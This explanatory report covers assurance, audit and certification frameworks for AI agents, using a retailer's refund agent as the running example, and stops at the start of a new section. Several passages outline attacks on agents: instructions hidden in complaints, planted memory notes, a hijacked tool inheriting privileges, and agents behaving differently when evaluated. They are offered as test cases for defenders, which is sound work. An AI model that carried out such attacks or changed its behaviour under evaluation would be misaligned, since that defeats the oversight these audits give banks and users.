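# Assurance frameworks for AI agents and the evidence they require

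## What it means to assure an AI agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, usually through tools such as an email account, a database or a payment service. Companies that build or use agents increasingly have to convince customers, insurers, regulators and their own boards that the agents stay within their limits. One way to do that is assurance, in which someone other than the responsible party uses evidence to check a statement against set criteria and reports a conclusion. Accountants developed the method for company reports and the internal controls behind them. Its use on agents is new, and Deloitte, which sells such work, concedes in *The Role of Assurance in an Agentic Ecosystem* that no method for it is universally accepted yet.

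Most of the statements at issue concern controls. A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm, such as a spending limit or a step at which a person has to approve an action. It is a claimed control while the operator has only stated or documented it, and becomes a demonstrated control once test results or operating records show that it works in the deployed agent.

### The agent and the system around it

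Suppose a retailer runs an agent that reads complaints and pays refunds, and the retailer tells its bank that the agent cannot refund more than $200 without a manager's approval. That limit is set outside the AI model, perhaps in the prompt (the written instructions the model receives on every run), the refund tool's code, the payment account's permissions, or a queue where a manager approves larger refunds. These parts, together with the model, the agent's memory and the environment it works in, make up the agentic system.

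In July 2026 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which issues certificates for agents, made the case for this distinction to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* argues that an assessor who looks only at the underlying model cannot establish whether the configured deployment is under control. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in that conclusion, but the argument does not depend on trusting AIUC. Two retailers can build refund agents on the same model. One has a refund tool that rejects any amount over $200; the other forbids such refunds only in the prompt. Every evaluation of the model gives both retailers the same result. Yet the coded limit holds whatever the model does, provided the agent has no other way to pay out money, while the prompt's limit holds only as long as the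 model obeys it. Model evaluations still matter to the second retailer because they bear on how easily a dishonest customer could talk the agent out of its instructions, but they cannot establish on their own that either retailer's refunds are under control.

No one can call a deployment controlled until someone has written down the agent's operating envelope, meaning the approved uses, tools, permissions and limits within which it may act. AIUC's definition also includes the agent's counterparties, the monitoring conditions and the rules for passing a case to a person.

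### How an assurance engagement works

A statement about an agent's controls would fall under *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB)'s general rules for assurance on anything other than past financial information. Every engagement under these rules has at least three parties. The responsible party answers for the subject of the examination (here the retailer, for its refund agent). The practitioner examines it, and the intended users, such as the retailer's bank, will rely on the result.

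In an attestation engagement the retailer does the first measurement itself. It compares the agent's conduct with the criteria, which are the written requirements against which an assessor judges, and states the outcome: from January to June, the agent made no refund over $200 without a manager's prior approval. The practitioner works out where that statement might be wrong, gathers evidence on those points, does more work where pieces of evidence conflict, and concludes in a written report whether the statement is free of material misstatement. Omissions count as misstatements. The retailer needs a reasonable basis of its own for what it states, and the practitioner's later work is no substitute for it. (There is also a direct engagement, in which the practitioner does the measuring.)

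A good deal of the protection comes before any of this. The practitioner may accept the job only if certain preconditions hold, and most of them would bite on the refund agent:

- Somebody suitable takes responsibility for the subject. This needs settling when one company supplies the model, another builds the agent and a third runs it.
- An assessor can identify the subject and measure it consistently. "The refund agent as configured in March" has a better chance than "our AI".
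- The criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliable means that different practitioners would get reasonably consistent results from them. IAASB rules out vague descriptions of expectations, so "the agent behaves responsibly" cannot serve.
- The intended users have access to the criteria.
- The practitioner expects to be able to obtain the evidence. If the retailer deletes its logs after thirty days, a statement about six months has very little under it.
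- The engagement will end in a written report and has a rational purpose. Here the practitioner considers who chose the criteria and what the engagement leaves out. A report on refunds would look odd if the same agent could also issue gift cards without limit.

If a precondition fails and nobody can fix it, the practitioner must decline the engagement unless the law requires it. If the law does require it, the report may not claim to follow the standard. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adapts these preconditions to single statements about agents. The statement "our agent is safe" fails them regardless of what the agent's logs contain.

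A practitioner can provide either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion on the statement. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement. The IAASB sets no numerical threshold for either level. Limited assurance ranges from just above trivial to just below reasonable, so readers need the summary of procedures to judge how much assurance a given report provides. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, partly because practitioners test selectively and partly because most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The conclusion also covers only the period examined. The practitioner offers no view on whether the process will keep working,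 which is a large gap for an agent.

### Tests, audits and certificates

People use several related terms interchangeably. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the shared vocabulary of two international standards bodies, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. Sending the refund agent 300 requests for more than $200 and counting the payments is a test. An audit is broader. The auditor gathers information, which might include that test result, the tool's settings and the refund log, and evaluates it objectively against requirements fixed beforehand.

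In accounting, attestation produces a practitioner's signed opinion on an organisation's own statement. SOC 2 reports, in which audit firms give opinions on service companies' controls, are an example. In certification, a certifying body issues a certificate that a system or organisation meets a standard. AIUC, which issues certificates itself, warns against equating them with assurance about a deployment, because meeting a standard's criteria may not show whether the controls in that deployment work. Accreditation is formal recognition that the assessor is competent and impartial. ISO/IEC accept that an accreditation body may draw its authority from a government, contracts, market acceptance or the owner of the certification scheme, so readers can learn little from the phrase "accredited auditor" unless they know who accredited the auditor.

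The assessor's relationship to the provider matters as much as the method. ISO and IEC call a provider's checks on its own product first-party and a customer's checks second-party. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no stake in the product as a user. An outside consultant who runs the retailer's internal audits under its direction is still doing first-party work.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish assurance from audit by scope, timing and purpose. In their usage, an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, to find faults and breaches. Assurance examines both the outcomes and the processes behind them throughout the system's life, aims to improve the system, and includes audit as one element. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" to cover all of this. Their evidence is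 preliminary. They tried their method on a document-tagging tool and a housing-allocation tool, neither presented as an agent, and interviewed six experts.

The attention to process suits agents, since a control often depends on people doing their part. The constructive side is harder to reconcile with what accountants mean by assurance. IAASB treats consulting as a different service from assurance, and lists self-review among the threats to a practitioner's ethical duties. An assessor who helped to repair the refund agent in March would be assessing some of her own work in June. Kim and colleagues also use "third party" more loosely, to mean people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. That could include another department of the same company, which ISO/IEC's definition excludes.

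### Design and operating effectiveness

Suppose a manager compares each department's monthly spending with its budget, looks into any gap of more than $5,000, and signs the sheet. Design effectiveness is whether this control would achieve its aim if she carried it out as described. It would not if the most likely fraud were an occasional false invoice for $800, however diligent she was. Operating effectiveness is whether the control ran as described over a stated period. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an American organisation for the audit profession, warns that a sign-off by itself gives little or no evidence, so an auditor who is given twelve signed sheets still has to find out which gaps the manager noticed, what she did about them and how she reached her conclusions.

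The refund limit can also fail in design or in operation. A cap of $200 per refund has a design fault because it allows ten refunds of $190 to one customer. If somebody switches the cap off during the Christmas rush and forgets to restore it, the fault is in its operation.

PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American audit regulator's standard on internal controls over financial reporting, ranks ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again oneself. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. Testing over a longer period produces more evidence.

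The PCAOB also lets an auditor conclude that a control does not work on less evidence than she would need to conclude that it does. It accepts that a control can be effective despite some deviations, because internal control never gives absolute assurance. Operators of agents often promise more than this. If a retailer promises that "no refund over $200 goes out without approval," a single unapproved refund makes the promise false, but an auditor of controls could record the lapse and still find the approval step effective, depending on how serious the lapse was. A bank would therefore be wrong to read the auditor's report as confirming the retailer's promise.

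### A ladder of evidence

The retailer could offer its bank six kinds of evidence for the $200 limit, ordered roughly from the kind that requires the most trust from the bank to the kind that requires the least.

| Evidence | In the case of the refund limit | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The retailer tells the bank that the limit exists | A claim to which the bank can hold the retailer |
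| Written policy | A dated document defines a refund, the limit and who may approve exceptions | Criteria, and enough detail to judge the design |
| Configuration | The settings of the refund tool show the limit switched on | Evidence that the control exists in the software, and of what the agent could do |
| Test result | A tester asks for $500, splits a claim in two, and hides instructions in a complaint | Evidence that the control held, or failed, against those attempts |
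| Operating record | A log lists each refund from January to June with its approval | Evidence of what the agent did in real use |
| Record that the operator could not have altered | The payment processor supplies its own list of refunds | A check on refunds that the retailer's log omits or misstates |

The ladder combines PCAOB's ranking, some rules of thumb from IAASB, and a distinction from Zhao, though no single source sets it out in this form. IAASB regards evidence as more reliable when it comes from outside the organisation, when the practitioner obtains it directly, and when it is documented. It allows exceptions, since an outside source may be ignorant or biased. Zhao distinguishes configuration from operating record, pointing out that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only a record of the run shows what it did.

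With only a statement and a policy, the control is still just a claim. A configuration is stronger evidence because it shows that the limit has been set in the system, but it doesn't show how the limit works on actual refunds. Test results and operating records begin to demonstrate that, and an assessor would want both. Six months of ordinary refunds may include no attempts to trick the agent, so a clean log could mean either that the limit is strong or that nobody challenged it. A tester can try to trick the agent, but only in ways the tester has thought of, and only on the version being tested.

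The top of the ladder needs the most care. An agent's actions may leave no trace outside its own log, as Zhao notes, so an omission there can go unseen. The remedy is a record written by a system that the agent does not control. But independence from the agent is weaker than independence from the operator. One of Zhao's examples is a mail gateway run by another team in the same firm. Its records will reveal an email that the agent left out of its log, but they will not satisfy a bank that distrusts the retailer as a whole, because the retailer's staff may be able to edit both records. The payment processor's list is more independent of the retailer. It shows that $450 went out on 3 May, but probably not whether a manager approved the payment first, so the bank still needs a trustworthy record of approvals.

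### What agents change

Much of this would apply to any software. Agents are harder to assure for three reasons, the most obvious being that they act. A chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person follows it, but an agent may already have made a payment based on a bad decision. Because agents act through tools, an assessor also has to look at sequences of actions, since checking each action separately can miss a problem. Each of those ten refunds of $190, for example, was within the limit. AIUC therefore wants monitoring to cover the order and consequences of actions as well as final outputs.

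Agents also vary between runs. Models usually generate text with some randomness, and in a long task, one different choice near the start changes what the agent sees and does afterwards. This affects how auditors should treat an agent's controls. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on a person, if the company's general IT controls work. A limit in the refund tool's code fits that expectation. A limit that exists only in the prompt is more like a control that depends on a person, because the agent usually follows it but may not always do so. A small number of tests can easily miss the failures. If the agent breaks the rule in one run out of a hundred, and the runs are independent, it still has about a 60% chance of completing fifty test runs without a fault (0.99 to the power of 50).

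A finding applies to one configuration, and an agentic system has many parts that someone can change quickly. AIUC's list of changes that should prompt reassessment includes the model or its version, the prompts, the tools, the permissions, the approval thresholds, the memory and the monitoring, as well as new uses and new threats. AIUC prefers a targeted reassessment where the operator can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. That may be easy for a new database connection, but it is much harder for a new model, which may interpret every instruction in the prompt differently. Auditors of financial controls face a milder form of the problem. When they test controls before the year-end, the PCAOB requires them to decide what further evidence they need for the remaining months. The retailer has the added difficulty that its supplier may replace the model without the retailer changing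 anything itself.

Deloitte concludes that assurance must become continuous, since periodic snapshots cannot keep up with agents that make thousands of decisions a day. It offers no data for this, and the conclusion favours a service it sells, but the point about snapshots does follow from how often these systems change. More doubtful is its expectation that outside assurers will largely stop repeating technical tests and examine the organisation's governance and automated monitoring instead. AIUC pulls the other way and argues that certificates and attestations about a provider do not show that a specific use is properly configured. (It sells assessments of specific agents, so each firm's view leads to its own door.)

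AIUC has the stronger argument about the $200 limit. Good governance makes it more likely that somebody checked the limit, but the bank wants to know whether the limit holds, and that requires evidence from the deployed agent. Deloitte's approach could supply some of this evidence if, as Deloitte itself stipulates, the outside assurer confirms that the monitoring data are complete and reliable.

### The frameworks by date

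Several of the texts relevant to agents are still drafts. The dates for the EU, OWASP, NIST, IETF and ISO/IEC 24970 entries below come from Zhao.

- SOC 2, older than AI agents: audit firms' opinions on the controls of service companies.
- ISO/IEC 42001, 2023: a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, against which it can seek a certificate.
- EU AI Act, 2024: a law whose logging and human-oversight duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.
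- OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, December 2025: a list of security risks from a software-security community.
- NIST AI 300-1, July 2026: draft templates from the American standards institute for documenting datasets and models, with whole systems left to future work.
- AIUC-1, release of 15 July 2026: a private standard that combines evidence about controls with technical tests of the agent.
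- NIST AI 200-2, August 2026: a draft framework for evaluating AI systems.
- ISO/IEC 24970, at the final-draft stage since 28 August 2026: an international standard on logging by AI systems.
- AI Identity Management System, September 2026: a draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force on how agents identify themselves and obtain permission to act.

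## Guidance and management-system certificates, which rest on documents

Most of what a company can show for its agents today ranks low on the ladder of evidence. Governments and industry groups have published long lists of controls for agents, and a company can adopt them all, or say that it has, without anyone checking. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, takes more effort because it requires an outside audit, but the auditor mostly reviews documents the company has written about itself.

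### The controls that governments recommend

Two government texts go into the most detail. The first is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates technology and media. IMDA revised it in May 2026 after hearing from more than 60 companies. The framework is addressed to organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The launch notice from the ministry, MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as guidance. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the second text, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), one of the American co-authors, announced it on 1 May.

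The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which on a strict reading rules out an agent that pays out money. IMDA instead asks each organisation to weigh how much damage an error would do, whether anyone could reverse it, how freely the agent decides, and whether the organisation can accept the risk that remains after all limits are in place.

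The guidance documents recommend mostly the same controls. An agent should have only the tools and data that its task requires. IMDA adds, as a rule of thumb, that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. The cyber agencies want the system to check permissions at every request, and they give an example of what can happen otherwise. A company gives its customer-support agent broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to the agent, which keeps using its old authorisation to reach sensitive account functions. From there the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

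Both texts recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, so that actions can be traced to the agent that took them. IMDA advises tying that identity to a person or department and recording whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. The cyber agencies suggest keeping a register of approved agents, refusing access to any agent not on it, and periodically comparing it with the agents actually running.

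IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and lists payments among the irreversible ones. If no reviewer can be reached, the system should refuse the action. The cyber agencies insist that the designers or operators, never the agent, decide when approval is necessary. They also want the system to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

IMDA's clearest advice is to prefer limits that software enforces outside the model over limits written in the prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget". The exception is harms that are hard to define in fixed rules, such as offensive content, where another model may catch more. A retailer that followed this advice would put its $200 cap in the refund tool and send larger refunds to a manager's queue. This would be a good design, but the bank would still have only the retailer's statement that it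 had been built.

### What the guidance offers by way of proof

Neither text leads to an audit or a certificate, but both contain advice on checking controls. IMDA recommends testing before launch whether an agent follows its procedures, routes cases to a person when required, and calls the right tools in the right order, with the right permissions and inputs. Its case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal-assistant agent, recommends testing the restrictions directly by attempting the forbidden actions. For the refund agent, a tester would request a $500 refund and check whether it is blocked.

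Human approval needs a different check, because reviewers can approve requests without examining them. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, and how long they take. If the retailer's manager approves 400 refunds in a row at four seconds each, she is probably not reading them. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret on its own, since the agent may be proposing sensible refunds, and IMDA sets no minimum rate. An assessor could test whether the manager is reviewing requests properly by including a few that should be rejected.

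IMDA's framework also includes case studies from companies, which describe their practices but do not demonstrate that they work. Dayos, an automation company, uses an agent for its internal IT requests. The agent handles the 60% that are low in severity and fully reversible, needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, and does not touch the rest. A reviewer audits a cross-section of the automatic cases biweekly. The case study reports an annual saving of $121,000 in licence costs but omits the audit findings, which an assessor would want to see.

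An accurate policy statement can still mislead readers, as Tencent's account of its coding agent, CodeBuddy, shows. CodeBuddy needs approval to run shell commands, which are typed instructions that control a computer directly. By default, that approval is permanent for the project or command, so one click can cover months of use. Tencent says the system can ask again if a later command looks suspicious, and the default may well be a sensible way to spare engineers constant interruptions. A policy stating that "a person approves shell commands" would be accurate, but most readers would assume that the person approves them every time.

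The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask for more on this point than IMDA does. They want operators to regularly assess whether an agent can get past its guardrails, monitors, input filters and human approvals, and to use the results to validate existing controls. They recommend using several independent monitoring systems to cross-check the agent's reports against system logs, and running agents in environments that prevent them from writing to those logs. They also recommend regular third-party reviews of "privileged architectures", but don't specify what a reviewer should conclude or report.

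In one of their scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, inherits the agent's excessive privileges, and uses them to modify contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carries out these actions. An assessor who only checked that every payment was logged under an authorised identity would find nothing wrong.

The agencies acknowledge that many existing evaluations are sensitive to small changes in wording, vary by scenario and capture only part of the conditions of real deployment. They conclude that these limitations can make reliable validation "nearly impossible", and they warn that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them. Their recommendation to validate controls with these methods still makes sense, because a tester who gets $500 out of the refund agent has shown that the limit failed,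 however crude the test was. The weakness of the methods matters when the tester gets nothing, because the limit might still fail in deployment.

The cyber agencies include an agent's internal reasoning among the things to monitor, but IMDA cautions that the reasoning a model writes out may not faithfully explain what it did. An operator can follow both texts by treating the written reasoning as a lead to investigate and relying on the payment record to establish what happened.

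### NIST's projects and the OWASP list

NIST, the American standards institute, is working on a narrower problem, identity and access control for agents. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence asked for comments on a concept paper on the subject, as Smith (2026) reported in *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls*. According to the consultancy IDMWORKS, the paper covers how an agent proves its identity, how an organisation authorises actions that change as the agent works, how to log actions and attribute them to an agent, and how to prevent prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that the agent reads. Comments closed on 2 April.

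The law firm Pillsbury notes that the project may lead to a demonstration of existing identity standards applied to agents. NIST's initiatives are not binding, though Pillsbury points out that NIST frameworks often influence supervisors and procurement rules. A working demonstration would be more useful than another list of recommendations because it would show that the controls can be built and work together, at least in NIST's installation. The retailer would still have to show this for its own installation.

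A second NIST project may come closer to specifying what counts as proof. IDMWORKS mentions overlays that adapt SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, to AI systems. A companion volume, SP 800-53A, sets out what an assessor should examine, whom to interview and what to test for each control. If the overlays for agents came with similar procedures, an operator would have a named control and a published way to check it.

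The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published on 9 December 2025, starts from the attacks. The security vendor Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describes the list as built from real incidents of that year. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* gives its categories, which include agent goal hijack, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and human-agent trust exploitation. The list's main control is a principle that Aikido, another vendor, summarises as "least agency", meaning that an agent should have only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes beyond limiting permissions, because the refund agent might need access to the payment tool without needing to decide for itself which complaints deserve a refund.

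A list of attacks is a good starting point for a tester. Against the refund agent, goal hijack could be a complaint with hidden instructions to pay. Memory poisoning could be a false note, planted in an earlier conversation, saying that the customer has a manager's approval. Trust exploitation could be a persuasive summary that gets a tired manager to click "approve". The list does not show whether these attacks would succeed. A vendor that advertises a product as "mapped to the OWASP Top 10" has matched its controls to ten headings, but may not have tested the product against any of the attacks.

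### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) turns some of this advice into requirements that an auditor can check, although they apply to the organisation. An AI management system is the set of policies, roles and routines through which an organisation decides what it wants from AI, manages the risks and corrects its mistakes. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply the standard, which has the same basic structure as ISO's standards for quality and information security.

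The organisation first decides which activities and AI systems the management system covers (its scope). Senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation then carries out three analyses, which are the core of the standard.

The first is a risk assessment. The organisation chooses a method that gives consistent and comparable results, identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious each problem is, and decides which risks need treatment. The retailer might list "agent pays a false claim" as likely but minor, and "agent pays a large false claim" as unlikely but serious. It would address the second risk with the $200 limit, and a responsible manager would have to accept whatever risk remained.

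In a separate impact assessment, the organisation considers the consequences for individuals, groups and society, including those of foreseeable misuse. An assessment confined to business losses would include a retailer's losses when its refund agent overpays, but could easily omit the harm to customers when the agent wrongly rejects complaints written in poor English. The organisation then takes the results into account in its risk assessment.

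The organisation then draws up a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies what it has included and left out. An annex to the standard supplies 38 reference controls on matters such as data, testing, event logs, suppliers and responsible use. The organisation may leave some out for good reason and add its own. Because the annex is written in general terms, the retailer has to work out for itself that responsible use of this agent requires a cap on refunds. Two companies can therefore hold the same certificate but have quite different controls.

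After that, the organisation has to keep the records, repeat the assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes, conduct internal audits, have senior managers review the system, and correct what goes wrong.

### The certification audit

ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for bodies that certify management systems, divides the first audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the documents, checks the scope and decides whether the organisation is ready for stage 2, including whether it is carrying out its internal audits and management reviews. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff, watches them work and reads records to find out whether people do what the documents describe.

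In stage 2 of the retailer's audit, the auditor might pick the refund agent from the company's inventory and ask its owner for the risk assessment. She sees the $200 limit listed as a treatment and asks for the test record from before the launch. She also finds that the prompt was changed in May and asks who approved the change. Then she has the manager show her the approval queue. These steps cover inquiry, observation and inspection. The PCAOB ranks performing the control again as the strongest test, which here would mean sending the agent a refund request for $500. She could ask for that test, but the certification rules don't require it.

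| What the auditor examines | What it might contain for the refund agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scope statement | Customer-service agents in the British shops | Whatever runs outside the scope |
| AI policy and assigned roles | The name of the person who answers for the agent | Whether she has the time and authority to act |
| Inventory and technical documentation | The model, prompt, tools and data sources | Whether the list matches what is running |
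| Risk assessment and treatment plan | Overpayment, with the $200 limit as the response | Whether the limit works |
| Impact assessment | Harm to customers whose claims the agent rejects | Harms that nobody thought of |
| Statement of applicability | The chosen controls, with reasons | How well each control works |
| Test records | Results from before the launch | How hard the tests were, and whether the same version is in use |
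| Change records, monitoring and event logs | The new prompt in May and its approval | Changes and actions that nobody recorded |
| Internal audits, management reviews and corrective actions | A lapse in the cap at Christmas, and the repair | Problems that nobody inside the company noticed |

If the auditor finds a major nonconformity, one serious enough to put the system's intended results in doubt, the organisation has to correct it before the certifying body can issue a certificate. For a minor one, a plan to correct it is enough. The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifying body carries out a surveillance audit of part of the system at least once a calendar year, and a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. It can also suspend or withdraw the certificate before then.

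### Who checks the certifying body

The value of a management-system certificate depends on whether the auditor can tell a serious risk assessment from a template. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) adds requirements for AI to the general certification standard. The certifying body must ensure that its audit teams understand AI systems and their risks as well as management systems. The standard also regulates how the body calculates the time an audit needs, which matters because an auditor with two days to review forty agents will read summaries instead of the full documents. The general standard bars a certifying body from offering management-system consultancy, so the firm that designs the retailer's AI management system cannot then certify it.

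Certifying bodies are themselves checked by accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States. The accreditor reviews the certifying body's procedures, examines its auditors' competence and watches some of them at work. It then grants accreditation for a particular kind of certification, so a body with a long record in information security may have no accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. Bodies can issue certificates without accreditation, so a customer who receives one should look up the certifying body in the accreditor's public register.

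The accreditor watches the certifying body, the certifying body audits the retailer, and the retailer supervises its agent. This chain gives the bank decent grounds for trusting the certifying body's conclusion about the retailer, but no step requires an outsider to test the agent.

### What the certificate supports

The certification rules reflect this limit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids a certified organisation to put the certification mark on a product or to use it in any way that readers could take to mean the product conforms. A retailer that sent its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in answer to its bank's question about refunds would invite the inference this rule is meant to prevent.

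The bank can fairly conclude that the retailer has a method for assessing AI risks, has put people in charge of them, and was following its own procedures well enough to satisfy an outside auditor. It can be less sure that those procedures cover the refund agent. The bank has to check the certificate's scope and ask for the statement of applicability, and even then it will not know whether the auditor examined this agent. If the retailer runs forty agents and the auditor picks four at random on each visit, the chance of examining the refund agent is 10% per visit, and about 27% for at least once over the first audit and two surveillance audits (1 − 0.9³). A sensible auditor would start with the agents that handle money, so the real odds should be better. But the bank cannot tell from the certificate, which, unlike many SOC 2 reports, does not list the auditor's tests and results.

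Another problem is that a company certified in January can launch a new agent in March under the same certificate, if the agent falls within the certified scope. Under its own procedures, the company should then produce a risk assessment and an impact assessment, which the auditor may ask for at the next visit. Until then, the bank is relying on the retailer to have followed its procedures.

A well-run management system can also miss some failures. The retailer could identify the risk of overpayment, choose the $200 limit, assign an owner, write the limit into the prompt, test it with twenty polite requests and file the results. An experienced auditor might question the tests, but she might equally find every required record in place, even though a dishonest customer could still talk the agent out of its instructions. Enterprise AI World's *AI Governance in the Age of Agentic AI* warns that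 governance which exists only in a policy document will not survive the speed and scale of autonomous systems. ISO/IEC 42001 requires more than a policy, since the auditor looks for records of people carrying it out, but a control can be weak even when its records are careful.

### The case for doing the paperwork first

The certificate still has value, because the better kinds of evidence depend on much of what it covers. Suppose an outside tester attacks the refund agent in March and every attempt fails. In April somebody changes the prompt to make the agent friendlier, and in May the supplier replaces the model. If nobody recorded these changes, the retailer cannot tell whether the March result still applies, and the tester may not know which version she attacked. With a dated inventory and a record of each change, she can see what has changed and decide which tests to repeat.

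IMDA gives a similar reason for change management, which is that a change to one agent can cascade through connected workflows. It recommends clear triggers for a review. According to PwC Singapore's entry in the framework, the team that built the firm's report-drafting agents monitors changes to the models and manages updates through the firm's standard process, so users do not have to notice the changes themselves. The entry does not show how well this works, but an assessor could question the team and sample the process.

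An inventory also protects against forgotten agents. IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without central management. A company could commission excellent tests of its twelve known agents while a thirteenth, set up by an employee who has since left, keeps paying refunds. Those tests would not reveal the thirteenth agent, but an auditor might find it by comparing the inventory with the list of active accounts.

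ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to have a routine for handling failed tests. If a tester reports that the agent paid $500 to a customer who told it a persuasive story, somebody has to own that finding, decide whether to stop the agent, pay for the repair and make sure that the next prompt does not bring the fault back. Without this routine, a company can collect alarming test reports for years and not act on them.

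These arguments justify asking for a management system early on, but not accepting one in place of the test. The management system makes the March result traceable to a particular version, but if nobody ran the test in March, the retailer only has a well-documented agent whose limit might not work.

The bank would learn more from a certificate that covered a single product, because it would know which system the assessor had examined, and that system could not be missed in a sample of the company's agents. The bank would still need to know what the assessor did. An assessor who reads the product's risk file can confirm that the developer foresaw overpayment and chose a limit, but needs test results from the version on sale to say whether the limit works. Those results would apply only to the product as the developer supplied it, and the retailer may have written its own prompt, connected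 its own payment account and raised the threshold to $300.

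## Control audits, which sample how an organisation operates

A SOC 2 report contains much more than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The fuller version, Type 2, lists each control the auditor tested, how she tested it and what she found, and the tests cover a period of months. Some of this evidence ranks high on the ladder, among the operating records, but most of those records concern what the company's staff did rather than what an agent did.

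The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for American accountants, sets the rules for SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) reports, and independent accounting firms sign them. Eric Ratcliffe, a partner at the audit firm 360 Advanced, told Silver and Lazzarotti in *We Get Privacy* that the reports are meant for vendors that handle customer data. In the refund example, the report would normally come from a supplier, such as a software vendor that rents the agent to the retailer and hosts it for many shops. The vendor would hire the auditor, and the retailer and its bank would read the report.

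### What a SOC 2 report contains

The vendor first describes its system: the service, the software and people behind it, the data it handles, and the main promises it makes to customers. Its managers sign a statement that the description is accurate and that the controls meet the criteria. The auditor examines both and gives an opinion with reasonable assurance.

The AICPA's trust services criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor chooses which of the others to add. For an agent that pays out money, the most useful addition would be processing integrity, which concerns whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. A report that covers only security could be clean even if the agent paid refunds to the wrong customers. Schellman, an audit firm, considers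 processing integrity very pertinent to AI systems but reports that it is typically one of the rarest categories in SOC 2 examinations, because it is generally relevant only to organisations that process transactions, such as payroll providers and claims processors.

Even an audit that covers the right category may not test the $200 limit. The criteria set general aims, and the vendor decides which controls to offer in response. It might answer a criterion on restricting access with a monthly review of who has access. If the vendor has promised its customers a refund cap, the auditor should expect to find a control that enforces it, but otherwise she may have no reason to look for one.

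According to the vendor Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2*, a Type 1 report addresses whether controls were designed, and a Type 2 report addresses whether they operated effectively over a period. For example, a Type 1 report dated 1 March could support the statement that the refund tool had a well-designed cap on that day, but only a Type 2 report could show that somebody switched the cap off at Christmas.

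Readers also need to check what the report covers. The vendor may exclude the controls of the company that supplies its AI model, as long as it discloses the omission. Reports also usually list controls that customers have to run themselves. For example, the vendor might provide an approval queue for refunds but let each retailer decide who can approve them. If a retailer gives that right to every sales assistant, it has no meaningful approval step, even though the vendor's report is still accurate.

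### Twenty-five access reviews from a year

Say the vendor runs twenty systems. Once a month, a manager reviews the list of people who can change each system's settings and removes anyone who no longer needs access. This matters for refunds because anyone on the refund tool's list could raise the cap or switch the cap off. There should be 240 reviews a year.

The auditor obtains the full list of reviews, checks that none is missing from it, and picks 25 at random. For each one she looks at the access list the manager worked from, the date, the names the manager removed, and whether those people really lost their access. (A signature alone would be weak evidence, as with the monthly budget sheets.)

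Suppose 24 of the 25 reviews are in order, but in the other the manager overlooked a contractor who had left in April. Auditors call this an exception. In a Type 2 report, the auditor would describe the test and record one exception in 25, and the vendor's managers could add a reply. She would also ask why it happened, whether the contractor's account was used afterwards, and whether another control would have caught it. If she decides that the vendor still met the criterion, her overall opinion can be clean, so someone who reads only the opinion could miss the exception. If not, she qualifies the opinion, or gives an adverse one when the problems are serious and widespread enough.

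If all 25 reviews are in order, the auditor still cannot conclude that all 240 were. The chance of a clean sample depends on how many reviews failed:

| Failed reviews out of 240 | Chance that a random 25 includes none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 12 | 26% |
| 25 | 5% |

A sample with no failures is decent evidence that the failure rate is below about 10%, though it is poor evidence that the rate is zero. This is often good enough for access reviews. If a manager overlooks a former contractor's account, it does no harm unless the contractor comes back to use it, and the manager has another chance to notice it in the next month's review.

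### When the agent acts thousands of times a day

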